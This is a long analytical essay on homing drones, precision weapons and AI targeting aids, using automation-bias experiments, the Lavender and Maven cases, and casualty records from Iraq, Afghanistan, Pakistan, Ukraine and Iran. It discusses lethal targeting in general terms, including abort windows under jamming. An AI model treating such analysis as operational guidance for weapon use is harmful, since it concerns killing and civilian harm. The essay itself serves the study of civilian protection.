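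An observer can't always tell why a weapon hit the wrong thing. The video of the Lancet that swerved into debris doesn't show whether it locked on to the wrong object or malfunctioned, and someone who had only seen the Khafji missile land couldn't have told which had happened there either.

Better homing could reduce the first three kinds of failure, but homing also causes some of them. An unguided shell that misses its target may hit a merchant ship by chance, but a homing weapon can turn toward the ship.

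### Why nobody can turn these cases into a rate

Each of these strikes proves that a certain kind of failure can happen in practice. The Jag Vivek strike, for instance, showed that a homing missile can hit something its crew did not designate. The strikes do not show how often such failures happen, because that requires counting all launches and all failures, including the harmless ones.

The Maverick's malfunction rate is hard to estimate. If the Khafji missile had been the only one of the roughly 5,000 fired in the Gulf War to malfunction, the rate would be one in 5,000. But most missiles that go astray over a desert hit sand, and nobody investigates those misses. If only one malfunction in 50 hit something that people cared about, the single known case would suggest about 50 malfunctions, or 1 percent of launches. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

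Even the number of launches is unknown for the Russian drones. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. If one in a hundred of those carried the new software, that would be 300 a month, plus any that got through. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so the strike on 6 July could be one failure among a few dozen flights or many hundreds.

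Whether a case becomes known also depends partly on who was hit. Friendly troops and neutral sailors have governments that ask questions, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia happened in a city where investigators could collect the wreckage. When a Ukrainian homing drone hits the wrong truck behind Russian lines, its pilot may have lost the video feed, and the people best placed to see the mistake are on the Russian side.

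## Experiments on the people who choose targets and watch the strike

In the Gulf War, American pilots mistook British vehicles for Iraqi ones and fired Maverick missiles, which homed accurately on the vehicles and killed nine British soldiers. A homing weapon can't hit the right target much more often than the person using it picks the right target, so it matters how good that person's judgement is and whether software improves it.

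A drone pilot may have up to three jobs. With a simple tracker, the pilot finds an object on the screen and selects it as the target unaided. If recognition software has already drawn a box around something, the pilot approves or rejects the proposed target. After the lock, the pilot may watch the video and call off the attack if something changes. Most of the relevant experiments study how people use a machine's advice. They also provide some evidence on unaided choices, but almost none on watching a strike.

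### Telling friend from foe unaided

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. In five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, people got an average of 2.65 right, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

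Participants compared the shapes of wings and tails with a guide, so these scores don't predict how often a drone pilot will mistake a delivery van for an army truck. Experienced pilots know the vehicles on their part of the front, but they see them through a poor camera. Still, the gap between the cadets and the civilians suggests that unaided identification depends heavily on who does it, and perhaps on how hard they try.

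### Taking a machine's advice

Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that deserves trust. Both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three friendly airmen in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automatic identification and partly to a practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

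*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes an older experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on Tomahawk cruise missiles that operators could redirect in flight. After an hour and a half of training, sixty-four engineering students chose from a printed table which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of the candidates and once without. For half of the students, additional intelligence made the computer's top choice the wrong one.

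The students decided faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. The additional intelligence may have caused some of those mistakes by making the problem harder, and Cummings and Guerlain don't report how students handled the same intelligence without a ranking. They were worried enough to leave the ranking out of their next prototype. But the students were choosing a missile for a target somebody else had picked, so the experiment applies to the right-target rate only by analogy.

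Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is closer to a pilot's task. After practice rounds, people had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Random advice should contradict people's answers about half the time, so they may have switched in as many as 46 percent of disagreements.

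People who are nearly guessing lose very little accuracy by following advice that is also a guess. Automation bias does the most damage when the person's own judgement is much better than the machine's.

Kahn and colleagues therefore looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. For trials in which the AI was wrong, their statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

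Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust, but this figure is doubtful. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so they seem to have kept nearly all of them. The 45 percent would then include many trials in which people were right from the start, learned that the AI agreed and had no reason to change their answer.

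### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine much more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They then saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

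| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct in the end when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, and people almost never changed their minds when it agreed. Accuracy over all trials therefore fell by about half as much as the table suggests, or roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. That is still a large loss from advice that contained no information, especially as the robot had told everyone it could make mistakes.

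People still changed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements when the robot was just a machine that showed its opinion in a text box, so its human appearance wasn't the main reason they gave way. They changed it somewhat less often if they had first judged the people in the photograph to be civilians.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military identification. It tested memory, and participants couldn't look again. Their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 percent. The cadets had a picture and a guide, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. A pilot who can see a truck clearly is more like the cadets, but becomes more like Holbrook's participants just after the picture turns to static.

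All of these people except the missile students also gave their own answer before they received any advice. Recognition software on a drone may draw its box before the pilot has formed an opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing overtrust by making people think for themselves first, so experiments that already do this may understate how readily pilots accept a box.

### Would trained soldiers do better?

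In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers or tasks unrelated to the participants' jobs. The four studies that found no such bias all had experts doing tasks that suited their expertise. Three others with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. This gives some reason for optimism, since people who care about the answer and know the subject seem to check automated advice more.

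*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped checking.

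*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, looked at advice on moral choices in military settings rather than target identification. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it, and someone who distrusts its moral advice may still trust it to identify targets.

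*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of loose talk about human oversight, cites a review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. This comparison is demanding, because a team that scores 80 percent counts as worse if the AI alone would have scored 85, even if the person alone would have scored 70. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that combining a person with accurate software gives the best of both.

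The experiments with numerical results cover different parts of a pilot's work.

| Experiment | Designating unaided | Approving a proposal | Watching after lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | No | Yes, but for the missile rather than the target | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes, in the first answer | Partly; advice came after that answer | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the first answer | Partly; advice came after that answer | No |
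| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes, from memory | Partly; advice came after that answer | No |

### Has someone who approves a target in seconds chosen it?

The best-known dispute about machine-proposed targets concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza to recommend targets from databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also put Lavender's error rate at around 10 percent.

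The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, which is a matter of the rules of engagement.

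These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show how long they spent on each one. And if commanders set a low threshold, a careful analyst who applied it correctly could still approve many wrong people.

The time a person takes doesn't show whether they have chosen a target. A pilot who knows tanks can recognise one in a second or two, and in every useful sense designates it by pressing the switch. But nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group, so an analyst who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is male will catch the few cases in which the software has flagged a woman by mistake and none in which it has flagged the wrong man.

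Under Directive 3000.09, approval probably counts as selection if the attack can't go ahead without it. That would make a bomb aimed at an approved target semi-autonomous, even if the analyst approved everything. But an analyst like that adds nothing to the right-target rate. The effect of a review depends on which proposals the reviewer rejects:

right-target rate = right proposals approved ÷ all proposals approved

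Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewer approves all of them, 90 percent of the approved targets are right. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and approves all the right ones, the share rises to 900 out of 950, or about 95 percent. If the reviewer rejects one proposal in five at random, it stays at 90 percent. To prove that its reviews work, a military would therefore have to show that reviewers reject wrong targets more often than right ones, not just that they sometimes reject targets. It could, for example, add known mistakes to the list and count how many get through.

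The same reasoning applies to a labelled box on a drone pilot's screen. According to CSIS, the software from ZIR System can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans and trucks, among other things. A pilot can check fairly quickly whether the box contains a minivan, but it is harder to tell whether soldiers are using it. The label may make it easy to forget to check.

### How long a pilot has to call off a strike

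After a drone locks onto a target, a person can still protect bystanders by aborting the attack, if the drone allows this. Kyiv Post describes a Ukrainian homing module with this option. For VGI-9, CSIS mentions only small corrections to the drone's path.

The time available is easy to estimate. TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. At an assumed 25 metres a second, the drone hits 16 to 20 seconds later. But the pilot's picture may be two to three seconds old, and a command has to arrive before the link fails:

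time to abort = (distance at lock − distance where the link fails) ÷ speed − signal delay

If the link lasts until impact, the pilot has 13 to 18 seconds. But CSIS puts the reach of portable Russian jammers near valuable equipment at 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on at 450 metres and loses its link at 250 stays connected for eight seconds, which leaves the pilot five or six seconds to abort, and then flies for ten seconds in which nobody can stop it.

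The table applies the same speed and delay to other cases.

| Situation | Flight after lock | Time to abort |
|---|---|---|
| Lock at 1,000 m, link works | 40 s | 37–38 s |
| Lock at 400–500 m, link works | 16–20 s | 13–18 s |
| Lock at 400–500 m, jammer covers the last 200–300 m | 16–20 s | 1–10 s |
| Lock at 150 m, link works | 6 s | 3–4 s |
| Link fails at the moment of lock | Any | None |

DroneXL (2026) gives the longest distance, reporting that operators of a newer system from The Fourth Law can designate targets up to 1,000 metres away. The shortest is the range at which the module Kyiv Post describes can track moving targets. Locking on early gives the pilot more time to change their mind, but the target looks smaller when they choose it.

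These figures assume a stationary target. A truck driving toward the drone at 30 kilometres an hour would cut a flight of 450 metres from 18 seconds to about 13. If it were driving away at the same speed, the flight would take 27 seconds.

The estimates also leave out the time a pilot needs to notice something, decide and press a button, and the time the drone needs to turn away. If all of that takes three seconds and the picture is two and a half seconds old, the pilot can't save a child who steps out from behind the truck when the drone is within about 140 metres.

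A lock can also fail in those last moments, as it may have done on the Lancet that swerved into debris. A person watching would have had to see the swerve, realise that the tracker had failed and work out whether the new target was harmless. If the picture was delayed, the weapon could easily have exploded before they had done so.

Wilson and colleagues want researchers to establish when people can intervene in a machine's decisions and whether intervening has any effect. A homing drone's control panel may be designed to keep an operator "on the loop", able to supervise the drone and intervene. But homing is most useful when jamming cuts the link to the drone, and the operator then can't do either.

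None of the experiments measured how well people use the seconds they do get. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no machine prompted them to. Such errors are the main danger for someone watching a drone that has locked onto a target. Holbrook's participants did make the final decision about whether to fire, but they made it just after a robot gave its assessment, and they had no time limit for identifying the target.

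A simple experiment could fill much of this gap. Testers could show pilots recorded approaches, have a pedestrian or a second vehicle appear in a few of them at different distances, and count how many attacks the pilots called off in time. They should also count the attacks called off for no good reason, because a pilot who aborted every strike would get a perfect score on the first count.

### Easier flying and shorter training

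CSIS argues that automation lets operators concentrate on more complex decisions. This is plausible, because flying an FPV drone by hand takes constant attention, and a pilot who is correcting for wind has less attention left for examining the target.

With most current systems, however, homing frees the pilot's attention only after the pilot has found and confirmed the target. The pilot can then use it only to reconsider the choice, while the link lasts. Cruise control or software that flies the drone to the area would help more with identification, because they free the pilot earlier. Homing could help indirectly if pilots who no longer worry about the final dive look longer before locking on, but not if they lock on from too far away to see the target properly.

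Simpler flying also means that pilots need less training. CSIS reports that 30 minutes to a day is enough to learn the autonomous functions. Flying by hand used to require many hours of practice, during which trainees presumably also got used to looking at vehicles through the drone's camera. A soldier with half an hour of training may hit as often as an expert once the drone has locked on, but still be much worse at choosing the target.

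The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this. The cadets were better than the civilians at identifying aircraft and resisting wrong advice, but the two groups differed in more than training, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. The students in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment had six practice sessions and had to pass a test, but they still chose badly more often when the computer was wrong.

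Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short course on a homing drone might put soldiers in the middle group, familiar enough with the software to trust it but not to know when it fails. This is speculation, because the survey measured general familiarity with AI, not training on a weapon.

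An invented example shows how the two effects of easier flying could combine. Suppose experienced pilots designate the right target 90 percent of the time when they fly by hand, and 93 percent with homing because they have more attention to spare. New pilots with a day's training manage 80 percent with homing. If the newcomers carry out half the strikes, the overall rate is 86.5 percent, below the original 90 percent even though the experienced pilots have improved. The overall rate falls below 90 percent once newcomers carry out more than about 23 percent of strikes.

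An army could raise that point by using some of the saved flying hours to teach recruits what enemy and civilian vehicles look like from above. It could also let new pilots steer while a more experienced person watches the same video and approves the target, if that person has time.

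## Whether civilians are safer: records of who was hit and why

Hit rates and experiments on operators give only indirect evidence about civilians. Counting the civilians killed and finding out why each strike hit them is a more direct test. Human rights groups, journalists, UN monitors and military analysts have compiled such records. Most cover laser- and satellite-guided weapons or drones flown by hand, and none separates out drones that home in on a target. The records are therefore better evidence about how people choose targets than about how well locks and trackers work.

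### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States used guided weapons to try to kill Saddam Hussein and other senior leaders. Human Rights Watch's *U.S.: Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) counts 50 such strikes. None killed its intended target, but the strikes killed dozens of civilians.

Human Rights Watch researchers spent five weeks in Iraq in April and May 2003. The organisation's *Accounts From 'Off Target'* (2003) describes more than 200 interviews with survivors, witnesses, doctors, coalition troops and others, and visits to dozens of battlefields and bombsites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the researchers visited the sites of four of the 50 leadership strikes, so the number of deaths from all 50 may well be higher than they recorded.

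Planners relied heavily on signals from the leaders' satellite phones, which located a phone only to within about 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about three hectares, enough for dozens of homes. If a leader was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, and a bomb aimed at its centre killed everyone within 35 metres, the chance of killing the leader was

(35 ÷ 100)² ≈ 12 percent

At that rate, all 50 strikes would fail only about once in 700 tries. The estimate is crude, because walls protect people and some strikes used several bombs, but it suggests that many of the leaders weren't in the circle. Reducing the bombs' CEP from six metres to one would have made almost no difference.

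The same investigation also contains good evidence for accurate weapons. It found that cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, caused more civilian casualties than anything else the coalition did. American and British forces used almost 13,000 of them, killing or wounding more than 1,000 civilians. A chapter reproduced by the ICRC credits the coalition with using more guided weapons in populated areas and generally choosing targets carefully. VOA's *Rights Group* (2003) reports that Human Rights Watch said the coalition took great care when attacking targets chosen in advance, such as government buildings, but blamed many of the preventable deaths on attacks on targets that emerged during the fighting.

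The cluster munitions caused roughly one casualty for every 13 used, while the leadership strikes killed at least one civilian for every two strikes. A strike with guided bombs on people whose locations were poorly known was therefore much more dangerous to civilians than a single cluster munition, although the cluster munitions did far more harm in total.

### How often the target is somebody else

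The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft* uses "target misidentification", a term from American military doctrine, for cases where a guided missile accurately hits a wrongly identified person. Homing can prevent misses but not the choice of a wrong target, so how much it protects civilians depends heavily on the share of civilian harm that comes from misidentification.

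Azmat Khan's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), an investigation for The New York Times, suggests that military records understate how often misidentification contributes to civilian casualties. Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and visited many of the strike sites. The assessments cited misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries.

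By those figures, incidents that involved misidentification caused, on average, more than twice as many casualties as other incidents. This makes sense, because a planner who believes a house contains only fighters has no reason to choose a smaller bomb or wait for the family to leave. But the sites weren't a random sample of strikes, so these percentages may not hold for the air war as a whole. They also imply that about two-thirds of the casualties at those sites had another main cause, such as bystanders being near a correctly chosen target.

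### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, found in classified records from Afghanistan that drones killed more civilians than crewed aircraft did. The records covered mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). The finding may seem surprising, because a large drone can watch a place for hours before it attacks, and its missiles usually carry smaller warheads than a crewed aircraft's bombs.

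Lewis's summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *‘That others may die’*, distinguishes between incidents and engagements. Drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties per incident, but drones were about ten times as likely to cause some per engagement. If an engagement is any attack and an incident is one that harmed civilians, then

casualties per attack = chance that an attack harms civilians × casualties when it does

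The first factor was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, and the second was about the same for both. A newspaper report on the study said that drones had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties", but that would be true of the totals only if drones and crewed aircraft had made the same number of attacks.

Both kinds of aircraft mostly used guided weapons, so a difference in miss distance can hardly explain a tenfold gap. Just Security reports that Lewis, too, thought the characteristics of the aircraft did not fully explain it. Drones may also have been used more to target individuals in villages, and jets to support troops in open battle. The number of drone strikes was rising steeply that year, so some crews may have been new to the work. Only the executive summary is public, so readers can't check how many incidents the ratio is based on. If there were only a handful,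 the ratio would be very uncertain.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion from public data and thought misidentification was the likely cause. Its comparison is weaker because the drone strikes and crewed airstrikes were largely in different countries and against different kinds of target.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis says that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

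### A stricter rule for the same weapon

American drone strikes in Pakistan come closer to an experiment, because the rule for approving a strike changed while the drones and missiles stayed largely the same. In May 2013, President Obama announced that the US would authorise a strike only with "near certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians.

Bennett-Jones, in an article for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked the strikes, compares the periods before and after the speech:

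| | Before the speech | After the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in Pakistan | 371 | 42 |
| Civilians killed | 416–953 | 0–6 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 1.1–2.6 | 0–0.14 |

Fewer strikes can't explain all of this, because at the earlier rate 42 strikes would have killed between 47 and 108 civilians. But a before-and-after comparison over nine years could reflect many other changes, such as better intelligence or different kinds of target.

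*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) uses a regression discontinuity design to isolate the rule's effect. This method compares strikes just before a cutoff date with strikes just after it, assuming that everything else affecting civilian deaths changed only gradually around that date. The paper estimates that the rule led to about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or about two fewer casualties per strike. Two per strike is close to the whole toll in the Bureau's figures, so the estimate implies that the rule removed nearly all of the harm.

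The choice of cutoff is the most debatable part. The Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* reports that policymakers said in interviews that the rule had come into use two years before the speech. It argues that critics who saw little effect, such as the lawyer Jameel Jaffer, had assumed the wrong date. This is reasonable, and the interviews are independent evidence for the earlier date. But Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes* describes the government implementing the standard between 2011 and 2013, and a rule that officials phased in over two years has no sharp cutoff. The killing of Osama bin Laden in May 2011 also badly damaged relations with Pakistan, which could have changed the number and type of strikes at about the same time.

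Other objections concern how casualties are counted. Reprieve, a human rights organisation, cites media reports that Obama secretly let "signature strikes" continue in Pakistan after 2013. These strikes target people for how they behave, without establishing who they are, so it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that they aren't civilians. Lawfare shows that the main databases of drone casualties differ in their methods and definitions of a civilian. Lewis criticised counts that include only confirmed civilians and leave out dead people whose status is unknown.

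The standard could also fail when officials applied it sincerely. In January 2015, an American strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA hadn't known they were in the building.

None of this seems enough to explain away a fall from more than one civilian death per strike to almost none. If even half of the estimated effect is real, changing the rule saved more civilians per strike than most improvements in guidance could have, because the missiles were already hitting what their crews aimed at. Accurate weapons had not been enough to protect civilians, but they made the stricter rule possible. A crew cannot be nearly certain of sparing civilians if its bomb may land 100 metres away or its aircraft cannot wait for a family to leave.

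### Short-range drones in Ukraine

The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine verify civilian casualties one by one and sort them by weapon. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives these figures for October 2026:

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
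| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| All weapons | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

From January to October 2026, the war killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218. Total casualties were 63 percent higher than in the same months of 2025 and more than twice as high as in 2024. Homing drones spread during those years, but so did nearly every other kind of drone, and attacks on cities intensified. The mission doesn't report how many of the short-range drones used homing, so we can't tell from its figures whether homing raised or lowered the toll.

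The records are also least complete in Russian-occupied territory, where Ukraine uses its own homing drones most. The mission verified 12 civilian deaths there in October, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90. The monitors have no access to the territory and couldn't check most of the claims.

The front-line city of Kherson is the best-known case of drone operators attacking civilians. RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* lists a mechanic cycling to work and a garbage truck among recent targets. In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces there had deliberately used drones to attack civilians, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The operators had watched their victims on live video. Ракурс's *FPV-дроны стали методом российского террора на прифронтовых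 территориях* reports that Ukrainian authorities have opened more than 16,000 criminal cases over short-range drone attacks on civilians since the full-scale invasion began. Opening a case doesn't prove intent, but it is hard to believe that all of these attacks were mistakes when the operators had working cameras.

This reverses the usual argument for precision. For an operator who has decided to kill a cyclist,

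expected casualties = attacks on civilians × hit rate × casualties per hit

If homing raised the hit rate of deliberate attacks on civilians from 15 to 75 percent and the number of attacks stayed the same, five times as many civilians would be hurt. Miss distance and hit rate would both improve, but the right-target rate would stay at zero. A clear picture wouldn't help, since the operator already knows that the person on the bicycle is a civilian. Homing could also remove one of the few protections people in a city like Kherson have, because jammers that stop a hand-flown drone near its target may not stop one that has already locked on.

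Estimating how dangerous each drone is would require a count of attacks. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the regional governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week, or about 29,000 a month. The UN's October figures for Kherson are 6 killed and 105 injured, which would be about one casualty for every 260 strikes. But 6,500 is a maximum, the UN figures may cover only the city, and October was unusually quiet, partly because of a local ceasefire. Even an accurate low ratio wouldn't show restraint, because defenders may have stopped most of the drones and people who expect to be attacked stay indoors.

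### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) counts 123 children killed. An Associated Press investigation, carried by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), found no complete list of the dead and couldn't establish how many munitions hit the school.

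The weapons seem to have worked, but the file describing the school was apparently wrong about what the building was. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images and verified videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. Michigan Public (2026), carrying NPR's reporting, also describes an attack with precision weapons.

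The fullest public account of that failure comes from unnamed American officials. According to a report by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), which summarises American coverage of the Pentagon's inquiry, analysts had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

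The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, was used in the planning. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it lets staff plan strikes in a single program and do hours or days of work in minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and Outlook India reports that the company says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

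Early accounts blamed people for the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Semafor's sources said much the same. The later reports of over-reliance on AI don't really contradict these accounts. If staff assumed that Maven would catch old data, but nobody had built it to do so, the software could have worked as designed while people skipped a check they would otherwise have made. This would be an error of omission, which most experiments on automation bias don't measure.

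*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are two years old and probably have little to do with Minab, because recognising a truck in an image is a different task from noticing that a building listed as military has become a school.

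A slower human review of the old file might not have caught the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers would probably have accepted the site as military unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. A check against independent information could have worked, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggests an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. It also explains that target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official called skipping it unthinkable. The Pentagon had an office for preventing such accidents, but NPR reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut it back dramatically the year before.

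The pace of the campaign may have mattered too. With Maven's help, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one target file in a thousand had the same kind of error, the campaign would have hit about 13 wrong targets that month, compared with one or two for a military that struck a tenth as many. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate. O'Connor also cites an Axios report that the American commander had warned by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. But a shortage of good targets can't explain the strike on the school in Minab, which happened on the first day.

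The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in the Jerusalem Post, cites a CNN report that the independent investigation began in March and that the military delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the US had carried out the attack. Until the findings come out, accounts of the roles of the old database, the staff and the software rely on what officials have told reporters anonymously.

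As with the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, better guidance would not have corrected the choice of target, and a badly aimed missile might have hit the naval base instead.

### What accurate weapons have going for them

People remember cases like Minab partly because the weapon hit the target people had chosen. The Pentagon rarely investigates when stray shells kill civilians, and no record lists the people who survived because a bomb hit its intended target. The New Republic's *Civilian Casualties of Drone Strikes* makes a related point about human rights investigations. Investigators often choose strikes because civilians died in them, so their findings can explain what went wrong but can't show how often strikes go wrong.

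Fewer stray impacts should protect people wherever misses cause much of the harm. For example, if the coalition had attacked the same military targets in 2003 with homing weapons instead of cluster munitions, most of those 1,000 casualties would probably not have happened.

The size of the explosion also affects how many civilians die. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit the grounds of a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered for humanitarian aid. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities count 72 dead, some of them in an underground shelter, and that the monitors have confirmed dozens of civilians among them. A small FPV drone could hardly have killed so many people. In the October figures, 22 percent of the civilians hit by glide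 bombs died, compared with 15 percent of those hit by short-range drones. Survival also depends on where people were and how soon help arrived, but a mistake with a smaller warhead should kill fewer people.

Crews can also call off some strikes. A crew that keeps a laser on its target can steer the bomb away at the last moment, and a crew with a drone overhead can wait for a family to leave before firing. This was probably one of the ways the stricter rule saved lives in Pakistan. The operator of a homing drone can call off a strike only while the radio link lasts.

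These are good reasons to expect less harm per strike from an attacker who wants to avoid civilians and has identified the target correctly. They don't show that total harm falls, because the attacker may carry out more strikes.

### Data that would separate accuracy from the number of strikes

An invented example shows why casualty totals can't settle the matter. Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones by hand, and a quarter of them hit the target the pilot chose. Every 100 misses hurt four civilians, and every 100 hits hurt two because pilots sometimes choose the wrong target. The army then switches to homing drones, three-quarters of which hit, and launches three times as many.

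| | By hand | With homing |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hits on designated objects | 250 | 2,250 |
| Civilians hurt by misses | 30 | 30 |
| Civilians hurt by wrong designations | 5 | 45 |
| Civilians hurt in total | 35 | 75 |
| Civilians hurt per 100 launches | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Civilians hurt per 100 hits | 14 | 3.3 |

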